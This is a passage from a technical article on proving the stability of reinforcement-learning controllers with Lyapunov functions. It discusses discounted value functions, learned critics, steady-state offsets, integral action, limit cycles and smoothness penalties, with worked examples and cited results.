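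Designers can also change the cost. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) start from a function V that some controller can decrease by a fixed fraction at every step. Their basic cost is V plus a penalty whenever V fails to fall fast enough, with no term for control effort. Under this cost, the optimal policy is locally exponentially stable for every discount factor between 0 and 1. This removes the need for γ near 1, but the designer must know a suitable V before training, and the proof again assumes that training finds the optimal policy.

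## Can the policy's own value function serve as the certificate?

Many algorithms fit a value function alongside the policy, and this function is a candidate for V because it resembles a Lyapunov function. If the cost of each step is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, the total future cost is also zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it should shrink as the system approaches the goal.

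Without discounting, this intuition is exact. Write c(x) for the cost of one step at x under the fixed policy. The Bellman equation is then V(x) = c(x) + V(F(x)), so

V(F(x)) − V(x) = −c(x)

At every step, the value function falls by exactly that step's cost. For the halving system with cost x², V is (4/3)x², and one step lowers it by x². *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the result for any deterministic policy, optimal or not, under conditions on the cost and the value function.

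### What the discount adds

With a discount factor, the Bellman equation becomes V(x) = c(x) + γV(F(x)). Solving for V(F(x)) and subtracting V(x) gives

V(F(x)) − V(x) = −c(x)/γ + ((1 − γ)/γ)V(x)

The second term is positive and works against the decrease. V falls only at states where

c(x) > (1 − γ)V(x)

At γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost from a state must therefore be less than 100 times the cost of the present step.

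The right side of this inequality, (1 − γ)V(x), is a weighted average of the present cost and all later ones, because the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. V falls when the present cost is above that average and rises when it is below, which can happen when later costs are much higher.

Suppose a pendulum has tilted 0.5 radians from upright, too far for its weak motor to hold, and the cost is the squared angle. The current step costs 0.25, so with γ = 0.99, V falls on this step only if it is below 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. But the pendulum has to swing through the bottom to get back up, and each step near the bottom costs almost 10. A few of those steps put V above 25, so V rises at the start of the maneuver even though the maneuver ends at the goal. Without discounting, V would fall by 0.25 on the current step.

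### Tests that a stable loop can fail

For the system x+ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal loop is stable for γ above 1/3, as derived earlier from the Bellman equation. Its value function V = Px² decreases whenever the state shrinks, so V is a valid Lyapunov function over that whole range. The published tests certify stability only over a smaller range because they use less information about the loop.

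The simplest test requires Q + (γ − 1)P to be positive, where Q is the weight on the squared state, here 1. This is the inequality above without the effort cost, and it holds only for γ above 3/4. At γ = 0.5, for example, P is 3.56 and the average cost is 1.78x². The test fails because the state cost is only x². Effort adds 1.64x², which brings the actual cost to 2.64x², above the average, so V falls even though the test fails.

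The matrix-inequality test of Postoyan and colleagues adds a positive quadratic term to V and passes only for γ above 0.809. It is also stricter because the inequality for the added term must hold for every possible action, not only the one the policy takes, and because the test replaces P with its undiscounted value, 2 + √5 (about 4.24), which is larger than P at any smaller γ. The added term doesn't help in this example, since shrinking it to zero gives the best bound, 4.24/5.24, or 0.809. Long and colleagues lower the bound to 0.623 by requiring only a weighted average of V over two steps to fall.

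With more than one state variable, the value function itself can fail on a stable loop. Gaitsgory and colleagues show this in their 2016 paper with a system of two state variables:

x₁+ = 2x₁ + u₁
x₂+ = x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂

The cost is the sum of the squares of both states and both actions. The test that ignores the action cost passes for discount factors γ above 0.846. Including the action cost extends this range down to 0.334, and the closed loop stays stable down to about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, the spectral radius is 0.949, but the value function V rises slightly from the state (0.109, 0.994). The value function is therefore not a Lyapunov function for γ between about 0.311 and 0.334, even though one exists.

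The gap is much wider in an example from de Brusse and colleagues, where the loop is stable for γ below 0.02 and above 0.12. They compare conditions on the value function, one of which holds only for γ from 0.97 to 1 and another only from 0.30 to 1, so neither covers the stable interval near zero.

In that example with γ = 0.9, V fails as a certificate because it rises from 46 to 49 in one step from the state (1, 0). It rises even though the spectral radius is only about 0.31, so the state converges quickly. The first variable feeds into the second with a gain of 3.88, so a state with a stage cost of about 2 leads to one with a stage cost of about 47.

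These linear examples all pass at γ = 0.99, a typical value in reinforcement learning. This is only modestly reassuring, because their costs rise for a step or two at most, whereas a pendulum's swing-up can last dozens of steps.

### An exact test for linear systems

De Brusse and colleagues close the gap with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. It adds a quadratic term s(x) = xᵀSx to the value function, and this term may be positive or negative. The sum V + s has to be positive away from the goal and fall at every step. By the discounted identity, the second requirement is

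s(F(x)) − s(x) < c(x)/γ − ((1 − γ)/γ)V(x)

The right side is the amount by which V falls, so it is negative where V rises. There, s must fall by more than V rises.

In the example at γ = 0.9, subtracting 0.5x₂² from V is enough. The corrected function is still positive away from the goal, and it falls from 46 to 42 in the first step from (1, 0). The subtraction works because V puts too much weight on the second variable, which grows during that step.

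The condition is exact because every stable linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀMx, and any such function equals xᵀPx plus the quadratic term with S = M − P. The test is therefore equivalent to looking for any quadratic Lyapunov function, starting from the value function. For a linear loop, an engineer could compute the eigenvalues instead. The idea matters for nonlinear loops, where a value function may be available but eigenvalues describe behavior only close to the goal.

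A correction can also be understood as a change of cost. Suppose we add λ(x) − γλ(x+) to the cost of each step, where λ is any function that is zero at the goal. If γᵏλ(xₖ) goes to zero, the λ terms in the discounted sum cancel, except for λ at the starting state. The new value function is therefore V + λ, and the ranking of policies does not change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping.

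Gaitsgory and colleagues used it in 2017 for costs that do not penalize the state directly. For x+ = 2x + u with cost u² and the state confined to [−1, 1], they use the correction λ(x) = −1.5x², which is again negative. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) similarly modifies the cost to turn a discounted problem into an equivalent undiscounted one. If the modified cost is positive everywhere except at the goal, the value function of the new problem is a Lyapunov function under standard assumptions.

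### What is wrong with a learned critic

So far V has been the exact value function, but reinforcement learning produces only an approximation, the critic, which has its own defects.

A critic does not satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. Let e(x) be its error at x, meaning c(x) + γV(F(x)) − V(x). The critic falls at x only if

c(x) > (1 − γ)V(x) + e(x)

Near the goal, c(x) goes to zero but e(x) generally does not. If the cost is the squared angle, the cost at 0.05 radians is 0.0025. A Bellman error of 0.01 there makes the critic's value rise over that step (as long as V is not negative), even if the exact value function would fall. An error of that size hardly matters for training, where returns are often in the hundreds.

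The critic is usually not zero at the goal either, as Long and colleagues point out. Subtracting its value at the goal makes it zero there but doesn't move its minimum to the goal. Suppose the goal is x = 0 and the learned function is (x − 0.02)², which has its minimum at x = 0.02. After the subtraction, the function is negative between 0 and 0.04, which violates the condition that V be positive away from the goal. If the policy settles beside the goal, even the exact value function has this problem, because the policy continues to incur cost after starting at the goal.

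Algorithms also fit the critic on only a sample of states, because in a continuous state space they can reduce the Bellman error only on a subset collected from trajectories or a grid (You et al.). The critic's values elsewhere are extrapolated. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the same weakness in certificates learned from stored experience, which may fail at states that a later policy reaches. It addresses this by mixing stored states, the only kind used in ordinary critic training, with states drawn uniformly from the whole admissible region and states chosen to violate the condition.

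Algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic introduce another mismatch because their critic includes a bonus for randomness. The cost of each step becomes c minus a constant α times the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's actions are. Subtracting the critic's value at the goal would remove the effect of this bonus if the entropy were the same at every state, but a policy is usually more certain of its action in some states than in others. With α = 0.2, an entropy difference of 0.1 changes the cost of a step by 0.02, as much as an angle error of 0.14 radians. The critic also evaluates the randomized policy, whereas the engineer wants to certify the one that always takes the mean action.

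No theorem covers such a critic directly, but *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) analyzes a related continuous-time problem with random disturbances and a penalty for departing from a reference behavior. If, up to a constant d, the running cost exceeds the discounted value by a sufficient margin, then the expected rate of change of V is at most −ηV + d for some positive η. This bounds the long-run average of V by d/η but does not prove convergence to the goal. A stronger penalty does not always make the loop more stable.

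### Adding a learned correction

Long and colleagues carry the correction term over from linear systems to trained policies. They keep the critic J fixed and train a second network φ, with the candidate

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²

The subtractions make V zero at the goal, and the absolute values and small quadratic term (β = 0.01 in the experiments) make it positive everywhere else. Training adjusts φ to reduce a hinge loss on simulated trajectories, and the method combines this with a decrease condition over several steps.

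The absolute value guarantees positivity but can distort the critic near the goal. For the critic (x − 0.02)², the first term is zero at the goal, rises to 0.0004 at x = 0.02, and returns to zero at x = 0.04. If the policy moves the state from 0.04 to 0.02, this term increases, and φ must compensate. Long and colleagues avoid the worst of this distortion by excluding a ball around the goal from both training and checking, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for a cart with a pole. They exclude it because trained policies often converge to a neighborhood of the goal instead of the goal itself.

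Their correction also differs from the exact linear test because it can only add to the critic. In principle it can still produce a certificate, since any positive multiple of a Lyapunov function is also a Lyapunov function, and φ can therefore grow until it outweighs the critic. But the certificate then consists mostly of φ, and the learner has gained little from starting with the critic.

### Replacing the critic with an undiscounted cost

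Tariq and colleagues discard the critic and return to the undiscounted identity. They choose a distance ℓ(x) from the goal and define V as the sum of its squares along the trajectory:

V(x) = ℓ(x)² + ℓ(F(x))² + ℓ(F(F(x)))² + …

This is also a value function of the trained policy, but for a cost the engineer chooses after training and without a discount. It satisfies a one-step equation:

V(x) = ℓ(x)² + V(F(x))

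A network can learn V from this equation using single transitions, without simulating whole trajectories.

If the goal is locally exponentially stable, V is finite exactly on the region of attraction. A finite sum requires ℓ to go to zero, so the state must converge to the goal. Conversely, a trajectory that converges eventually comes close enough for its distance to shrink geometrically, which makes the sum finite. Asymptotic stability alone does not guarantee a finite sum. The loop x+ = x − x³ converges to zero from every small starting state, but x² is still roughly 1/(2k) after k steps, so the sum of the squares is infinite.

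The loop x+ = x² shows how V grows near the boundary of the region of attraction. The loop converges to zero from any state between −1 and 1, and x = 1 is a second fixed point. With ℓ(x) = |x|, V is x² + x⁴ + x⁸ and so on, which is 2.1 at x = 0.9, 5.3 at 0.99, 8.6 at 0.999 and infinite at 1. A level set with a high enough ρ therefore covers as much of the region of attraction as the engineer wants. A discounted value function stays finite at x = 1, where it equals 100 for γ = 0.99.

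Tariq and colleagues trace this idea to Vladimir Zubov, who in 1961 characterized regions of attraction through a differential equation, and to Vannelli and Vidyasagar, who in 1985 defined maximal Lyapunov functions, which are finite exactly on the region of attraction. Later work extended the idea to discrete time. Many Zubov-type methods rescale V, for example as W = 1 − exp(−V), which stays below 1 inside the region and reaches 1 at its boundary. Tariq and colleagues instead train directly on the one-step equation.

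For a fixed policy, this equation avoids the multiple solutions that You and colleagues found when the policy is unknown. Applying it repeatedly along a trajectory that converges to the goal shows that V at the starting state equals the accumulated cost plus the limit of V at the goal. If V is continuous and zero at the goal, that limit is zero, so the equation has only one solution on the region of attraction. At a second fixed point, the equation becomes V = ℓ² + V, which no finite number satisfies. A network therefore has an error of at least ℓ² there, however long it trains.

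Dropping the discount makes V harder to approximate. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) shows that discounting smooths the value function, because it shrinks the effect of later errors. Without discounting, errors in the one-step equation add up. Tariq and colleagues prove that if the equation holds to within η everywhere in a suitable level set, the error in V is at most kη plus the error near the goal. The factor k depends on how many steps the policy takes to get there. An error of 0.001 per step can grow to 0.3 over 300 steps.

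One step near the goal lowers V by too little for a network to learn, so Tariq and colleagues compute the leading term of V there exactly. Let A be the matrix of the linearized closed loop, and let xᵀQx approximate ℓ(x)² near the goal. If the spectral radius of A is below 1, the equation

AᵀPA − P = −Q

has exactly one solution P, and V is close to xᵀPx near the goal. For the halving system this gives P = 4/3, the value function from the start of this section. The candidate blends the quadratic with a network part V₀:

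V(x) = (1 − s(x)) xᵀPx + s(x)V₀(x), with s(x) = ‖x‖²/(‖x‖² + r²)

The two parts have equal weight at distance r from the goal, and the network's weight is about 1 percent at a tenth of that distance. The candidate is certain to decrease within some neighborhood of the goal, whatever the network has learned, but the method does not compute the size of that neighborhood.

Farther out, training does not guarantee that the network is accurate enough, so Tariq and colleagues check the decrease of the finished candidate in a separate step, as with any other V. Their theorem requires the error in V to stay below half the squared radius of the zone around the goal that they treat separately. With their radius of 0.1, the limit is 0.005.

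The goal must also be an exact fixed point of the closed loop, because the undiscounted accumulated cost is infinite if the system settles beside the goal. Tariq and colleagues therefore subtract the policy's output at the goal from its output at every state before they learn V.

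## Why do trained policies settle beside the goal?

A policy can keep a system at the goal only if it outputs exactly the action that holds the system there. A robot standing on level ground needs an action of zero, while an aircraft in level flight needs a particular deflection of its control surfaces. This holding action, u*, satisfies f(0, u*) = 0. In most systems, the goal is a fixed point of the closed loop only if π(0) = u*.

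Ordinary training does not enforce this equation, and a small remaining error hardly affects the return. None of the 48 policies that Tariq and colleagues trained had the right output at the goal. Some designs, such as the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, satisfy the equation by construction, but most reinforcement learning software uses plain networks with biases.

### An offset of any size rules out a proof

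Suppose the state that follows the goal, p = F(0), is not the goal. Any Lyapunov function V has V(0) = 0 and V(p) > 0, so V rises in the step from the goal to p. The decrease condition does not apply at the goal, but it does apply at nearby states, and because V and F are continuous, V also rises from every state close enough to the goal.

Adding a constant b to the halving system shows the effect:

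x+ = 0.5x + b

The state settles at x = 2b, the solution of x = 0.5x + b. With V = x², the change in one step is −0.75x² + bx + b², which is positive between −2b/3 and 2b. For b = 0.01, V rises between about −0.007 and 0.02 and falls outside that interval. If a learner samples states evenly between −1 and 1, only about one sample in 75 falls in the interval. No choice of V removes the set where V rises, though a different V can change its shape.

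This loop is still as stable as the original. If y = x − 2b is the state measured from the resting point, then y+ = 0.5y. The function (x − 2b)² therefore falls by three quarters at every step, from every starting state, which proves that the state converges to 2b.

A policy that corrects errors slowly turns a small offset in its action into a large one in the state. The loop x+ = ax + b, with a between 0 and 1, settles b/(1 − a) away from the goal. This distance is 2b when a = 0.5 but 100b when a = 0.99, because a larger a means slower correction.

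### How large the errors are

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to follow another at a set distance. With a quadratic cost, the car settled 0.27 m from the correct distance. Its total cost over an episode was 9.24, compared with a numerically computed optimum of 9.12. Under the cost weights they report, a 0.27 m error lasting all 600 steps would add only about 0.065 to the total, or 0.7 percent.

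If the cost penalizes the absolute error instead of its square, the same offset adds much more to it. The increase would be about 3.6, on top of an optimal cost of 19.79. With this cost, the trained car settled within 0.003 m of the goal, though its acceleration changed more abruptly. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the quadratic cost and adding a penalty on the accumulated error, which left errors of 0.007 and 0.009 m in two versions. Any of these results would be good enough for a passenger, but a Lyapunov function centered at the goal cannot certify a policy that settles 3 mm away, just as it cannot certify one that settles 27 cm away.

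Penalizing the accumulated error works because a constant error makes the sum grow at every step. With γ = 0.99, an error that stays at 0.05 forever adds up to a total penalty of 0.25 if the penalty is the square of the error, as calculated earlier, but about 4,900 if it is the square of the running sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) uses a similar penalty, treating the integral of the error as an extra state variable.

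Offsets can also appear only on the real machine. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in a simulator and flew it on a small unmanned aircraft. It followed the commanded roll and pitch angles about as well as a standard autopilot, except for a persistent error that had not appeared in the simulator. During training, the reward gave full credit for any angle error within 3 degrees, and penalties on abrupt and large control movements lowered the policy's gain for small errors. A lower gain usually means a larger steady error for the same disturbance.

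The policy already received a running sum of past errors, but the sum decayed by 1% each step, I+ = 0.99I + e. If the error stays at e, this sum settles at 100e. It therefore acts like a stronger response to the present error and cannot sustain a correction once the error is zero. Bøhn and colleagues tried a sum with slower decay, a sum with no decay, a separate integrator with learned gains, a more graded reward, and disturbances during training. Some of these reduced the error, but none removed it. They suspect that the policy overfitted to the simulator and that its saturating units limited the effect of the sum too early. Near level flight, the policy's response to a small accumulated error had the wrong sign.

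### Subtracting the output at the goal

The most direct repair is the subtraction that Tariq and colleagues use. In general form, it replaces the policy by

π(x) − π(0) + u*

which equals u* at the goal. It needs no retraining, and it makes the goal an exact fixed point of the model. On hardware it works only if the model gives the right u*. During the flight tests, the aircraft suffered damage and the team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape, which changed the deflection needed for level flight. Subtraction based on the old value would have left an offset.

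Subtraction also leaves the slope of the policy unchanged, and the slope decides whether the goal is stable. Take the system x+ = x + u, whose holding action is zero, with the policy π(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x − 5x². The closed loop is

x+ = 0.1 + 1.5x − 5x²

The state moves from the goal to 0.1 and then to 0.2, where it stays. The slope of the loop at 0.2 is −0.5, so this fixed point is stable. Subtracting π(0) = 0.1 from the policy leaves x+ = 1.5x − 5x². The goal is now a fixed point, but the slope there is still 1.5, so small errors grow by half at each step. A state slightly above the goal settles at a new fixed point at 0.1, and a state slightly below it diverges.

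The original loop worked because it settled at a state where the policy pushed in the right direction. Subtraction moves the fixed point to the goal, where the policy may push the wrong way. Tariq and colleagues found that several of their policies settled near the goal before this correction, but that the goal was unstable after it.

In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) found that some plain networks failed to stabilize an unstable system with 64 state variables, even though their outputs were very close to the optimal actions on test data. In one case the trajectory followed the optimal one for about 15 time units and then became unstable. The researchers fitted the networks to examples of optimal control rather than using reinforcement learning. They trained 50 networks of each design on data sets of different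 sizes and simulated each network from 100 starting states.

An earlier design, QRnet, combined the network with the value function of a linear quadratic regulator, which gave the policy a good slope near the goal. All but two of these controllers stabilized the system, but they settled at states other than the goal. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues then added the subtraction. One of their two new designs, apart from a smooth limit on the action, is

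u = u* − Kx + N(x) − N(0)

where N is the network and K is the gain of the regulator. All controllers of both new designs stabilized the system and reached the goal to within the accuracy of the simulation. The network still contributes its own slope at the goal, so the result is not guaranteed, but they report that this contribution is usually small. Their networks trained with the linear term in place. An engineer who adds −Kx to a finished policy changes its actions at every state and has a new controller to test.

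Accuracy alone limits the offset but does not remove it. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that if a controller's output is within δ of a stabilizing optimal controller's at every state, and δ is small enough, trajectories that start near the goal end up within a distance of it proportional to δ.

### Adding an integral state

Control engineers usually remove steady errors with integral action, which adds up past errors and feeds the sum back into the control. *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the need for it with a robot climbing a slope. If the driving force is proportional to the speed error, the robot needs some error to produce any force, so it climbs too slowly. The sum of past errors can supply the force even when the present error is zero.

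In the example with the constant b, let q be the sum and K its gain:

x+ = 0.5x + b − Kq
q+ = q + x+

At a fixed point, q no longer changes, so x must be zero. The sum q settles at b/K, where it cancels b, even though the controller is never given b's value. If K is too large, the loop becomes unstable. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), a paper on steering language models, derives the exact range of stable gains for scalar loops of this form, which here is 0 < K < 3.

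The certificate now has to include q. From x = 0 and q = 0, the state first moves away to x = b, so no function of x alone can fall at every step. For K = 0.5, the function

V = x² + (q − 2b)²

halves at each step and proves that x converges to the goal. Its center depends on b. Because this loop is linear, the same proof works for every b, but with a neural policy a different disturbance can require a new search.

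In *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) built integral action into the policy. They doubled the network's outputs, sent half through an integrator, and added the result to the other half. They compared this design with the ordinary one on two simulated tasks, regulating the voltage of a small power grid and the current of an electric motor. For each task, they trained 550 policies per design.

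With an integrator, the best policy's steady-state score fell from 0.0528 to 0.0273 on the grid task, a reduction of 48 percent, and from 0.1236 to 0.0473 on the motor task, a reduction of 62 percent. Weber and colleagues state a reduction of up to 52 percent, which appears to be the share of the grid score that remained. The score averages the square root of the error, so the errors themselves probably fell by more. However, results varied widely between training runs, and on the motor task the median policy was slightly better without the integrator.

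A conventional controller with integral action scored 0.0276 on the grid, about the same as the best learned policy, but 0.0002 on the motor. The difference may come from what each integrator adds up. The conventional integrator adds up the error itself, so it stops only when the error is zero. The learned version adds up a network output, so it stops wherever that output is zero, and again nothing in training places that point exactly at the goal.

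An external integrator that receives the true error avoids this problem. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, added integral action to a policy that controls plasma height in a fusion device. In a simulation of a plasma discharge not used in training, a time-weighted measure of the error fell from 14.1 to 3.1, while the average coil voltage rose from 24.4 to 30.3 volts. The error measure fell even more for a linear quadratic regulator, from 96.1 to 9.2, so controllers without neural networks can have such errors too.

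If the motor is already at its limit, integral action causes a later overshoot because the sum keeps growing without any effect. Weber and colleagues therefore reduce the sum whenever the action reaches its limit. Integral action also delays the response, and Bøhn and colleagues argue for keeping it out of the fast inner control loop. They instead estimated the steady error and shifted the commanded angle by that amount, which eliminated the error in a test flight.

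*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (2025) automates this idea by giving the policy shifted "fake goals". Suppose shifting the commanded goal by one unit moves the resting state by g units. Shifting the goal by the current error e then leaves an error of (1 − g)e, which is smaller in magnitude than e if g is between 0 and 2. This works only if the policy is already stable and follows its commands.

### Moving the certificate

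The last option is to keep the policy unchanged and center the certificate on the state where the system actually settles. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues find this state with a numerical root-finder, then linearize the loop there to test its stability. In discrete time, this means solving F(x̄) = x̄ and checking that the spectral radius of the Jacobian at x̄ is below 1. The change of variables y = x − x̄ then moves the fixed point to zero, so the standard methods for finding a Lyapunov function apply.

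The resulting proof guarantees that the system converges to x̄, so the final error is exactly the distance from x̄ to the goal. This error is often acceptable, for instance if a robot arm stops 0.2 mm from its target. But a heavier load or a weaker motor moves x̄, which changes the final error.

A root-finder returns x̄ with a small rounding error, so a function centered at this approximate value fails close to the true fixed point for the same reason that V failed near the goal. The engineer must either exclude a tiny neighborhood from the check or prove separately that it contains a stable fixed point. If the spectral radius at x̄ is above 1, moving the certificate there does not help, because the system may keep moving around the goal without ever settling.

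## Why do some policies keep oscillating around the goal?

A policy can output exactly the right action at the goal and still never bring the system to rest there. The state overshoots, the policy pushes it back too hard, and the state overshoots on the other side.

### A cycle rules out a certificate

Suppose the closed loop passes through the states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and then returns to x₁, without ever reaching the goal. Such a repeating sequence is a limit cycle, in the broad sense of the term. The earlier argument about a cycle between two states extends to any length, because V would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value:

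V(x₁) > V(x₂) > … > V(xₙ) > V(x₁)

Therefore, no Lyapunov function can exist on a region that contains the cycle. The oscillation need not repeat exactly, because the convergence proof for Lyapunov functions also rules out a bounded trajectory that wanders irregularly but stays at least some minimum distance from the goal.

A small example has this problem everywhere. The system is x+ = x + 0.1a, where the action a must lie between −1 and 1, and the policy pushes toward the goal with a gain of 30:

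x+ = x − 0.1 clip(30x, −1, 1)

The clip function limits 30x to the range from −1 to 1. When the state is more than 1/30 from the goal, the action is at its limit and moves the state by 0.1. Closer in, the update is x+ = −2x, so the error changes sign and doubles at each step, which makes the goal an unstable fixed point.

From 0.95, the state takes nine steps to reach 0.05, then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever. Every state with size between 1/30 and 1/15 belongs to a two-step cycle of this kind. Starting closer to the goal doesn't help. From 0.001, the error doubles until the state reaches 0.064, and then the state alternates between 0.064 and −0.036. The state reaches the goal only if it starts at a multiple of 0.1.

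No region around the goal has a Lyapunov function, then, however small the region. Subtracting the policy's output at the goal changes nothing, because that output is already zero. (A weaker guarantee does hold, since the state always ends up within 1/15 of the goal.)

The cycle adds little to the total cost. With cost x² and γ = 0.99, the total from 0.95 is 3.485. The best policy with the same action limit follows the same path to 0.05, then steps onto the goal, for a total of 3.259. The cycling policy's total is 7 percent higher, about the same increase as starting 0.02 farther away. Once the state is in the cycle, the remaining cost is 0.25, the same as for a permanent offset of 0.05, because squaring removes the sign.

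### Why training favors switching

Penalizing effort would change this calculation. Adding a penalty of only 0.01a² per step would raise the penalty for the cycle from 0.25 to 1.25. But many tasks have no such penalty, and in those tasks the best action is usually an extreme one.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) explains this with a standard result from optimal control. In many mechanical systems, the action a enters the equations of motion linearly. If the objective doesn't penalize effort, the benefit of an action is also linear in a, so it is greatest at one end of the allowed range. The optimal policy therefore switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to |a| adds a third option, doing nothing, while a penalty proportional to a² generally makes intermediate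 actions optimal.

At some states the line is flat, and the theory no longer determines the action. A policy limited to the two extremes may then have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which is called chattering. A digital controller can switch only once per time step, so each push lasts too long and the state overshoots.

In the example, sampling alone causes the cycle. If 0.1 is the length of a time step in seconds, the same policy acting continuously would bring the state smoothly to the goal. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the slope at the goal is −0.5 instead of −2, and the loop is stable. A proof for the continuous-time system therefore doesn't apply to a controller that acts ten times per second.

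Seyde and colleagues tested how far trained policies rely on extreme actions by replacing the usual bell curve over actions in four algorithms with a choice between the minimum and the maximum. On most tasks, the restricted policies scored about as well as the originals. The unrestricted policies also drifted to the extremes, especially on walking tasks and on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The cart-pole swing-up was different because its reward penalizes effort. The ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and nearly zero force to balance it. The restricted policy also balanced the pole, but it kept incurring the effort penalty because it could not use less force.

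How often a policy outputs actions near the limit depends on the training algorithm as well as the task. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of actions above 95 percent of the limit when trained policies run without exploration noise. On one maze task with a simulated humanoid, the share was 0.7 percent for one algorithm and 92.3 percent for another.

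Extreme actions far from the goal don't prevent a proof, provided that the policy switches to smaller actions before it reaches the goal. Some tasks don't reward it for doing so. In a test problem from *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), a frictionless cart must reach the goal in the shortest time, and intermediate actions are never optimal. The episode ends when position and velocity are both below 0.1, so the reward never depends on how well the policy would hold the cart there.

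In other tasks the oscillation is easy to see. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a policy that steers aircraft along a route and receives no penalty for issuing commands. The policy issued a command at almost every step, 113 per episode on average, and frequently alternated between left and right around the centerline.

### How noise can hide a cycle

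Exploration noise makes small cycles hard to notice during training. Suppose the noise in the example moves the state by about 0.05 per step. Even a policy that cancels any error in one step stays about 0.05 from the goal on average and has the same cost per step as the noise-free cycle. The cycle becomes easy to see only when the engineer turns off the noise, which is when certification begins.

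Noise can even remove a cycle. Agbo Bidi, Coron and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Control Theory*, trained a policy to eliminate a simulated mosquito population by releasing sterile males. They then fitted an explicit formula, with a minimum release of zero, to the network's output. Under this formula, the population cycled without converging, but adding a little noise made it fall toward zero.

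The cause was the lower limit on the action. A release cannot be negative, so the noise could only raise the smallest releases, which put the average minimum slightly above zero. When the minimum was set to 10, against a maximum of 300,000, the system converged without noise. Agbo Bidi and colleagues support this with simulations from many starting states, but they have no proof. Their case also shows that a system can behave in qualitatively different ways with and without noise, so good behavior during training is weak evidence about the loop an engineer wants to certify.

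### Measurements of instability

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, and is different from a Lyapunov function. If the largest exponent is negative, small disturbances die out. If it is positive while the sum of all the exponents is negative, the motion is chaotic, meaning nearby trajectories separate but remain in a bounded region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Soft Actor-Critic and a similar algorithm, TD3, produced negative exponents on the three simple tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up). Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on the predictions of a learned model, produced chaotic motion on all three. Its trajectories kept orbiting in a region of high reward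 instead of converging, though it still scored 979 out of 1,000 on the balancing task.

On the four harder tasks, which involve a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaos. In one run, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different trajectory after about 50 steps. Dreamer V3 had its largest exponent, 0.169, on the task where the walker only has to stand, with a score of 973, so the chaos is not just a side effect of having to move.

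These numerical estimates come from three training runs per algorithm and task. A positive exponent is strong evidence against convergence, but a negative one does not prove that the state reaches the goal, because nearby trajectories can also merge onto a cycle. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found such cycles in policies with memory that played games and navigated mazes. The system returned to the same loop after disturbances, and the measured exponents were mostly negative. Repeated episode resets helped create those loops, so they are weak evidence of how often controllers cycle around a set point.

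Young and Pugeault also added a penalty on diverging predictions to Dreamer V3's training. The exponent for the standing task fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but the exponents stayed positive on six of the seven tasks.

### Penalizing abrupt actions

A more common remedy is to penalize abrupt changes in the action. In the example's cycle, the action flips between −1 and 1, so its squared change is 4 at every step. Even with a weight of 0.01, this penalty is 16 times the penalty for the position error.

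*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS, a method that adds a temporal smoothness penalty to the training loss and raises its weight gradually, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Across five tasks and two algorithms, CATS reduced a measure of high-frequency action by 63 percent on average. On a pendulum task with Soft Actor-Critic, the measure fell from 0.98 to 0.29 while the return went from −149.3 to −149.0. The original policy's extra switching had almost no effect on its return, so training for return alone did little to remove it.

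Smoothness sometimes conflicts with task performance. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that imitate recorded motions, found that removing smoothness penalties from the reward improved tracking but increased high-frequency action on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Seyde and colleagues found that when rewards were rare and effort was penalized, ordinary policies learned to save effort and never found the reward.

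Even if a penalty stops the oscillation, the state may settle in the wrong place. Ahn and colleagues moved policies from a simulator to a real robot arm, which had to hold its hand near a target for one second. They compared CATS with plain Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and with CAPS, an older method that also penalizes differences between actions at neighboring states.

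| Policy | Within 5 cm, simulator | Within 5 cm, real arm | Within 10 cm, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.5% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| CAPS | 99.9% | 0% | 50.0% |
| CATS | 100% | 16.7% | 72.2% |

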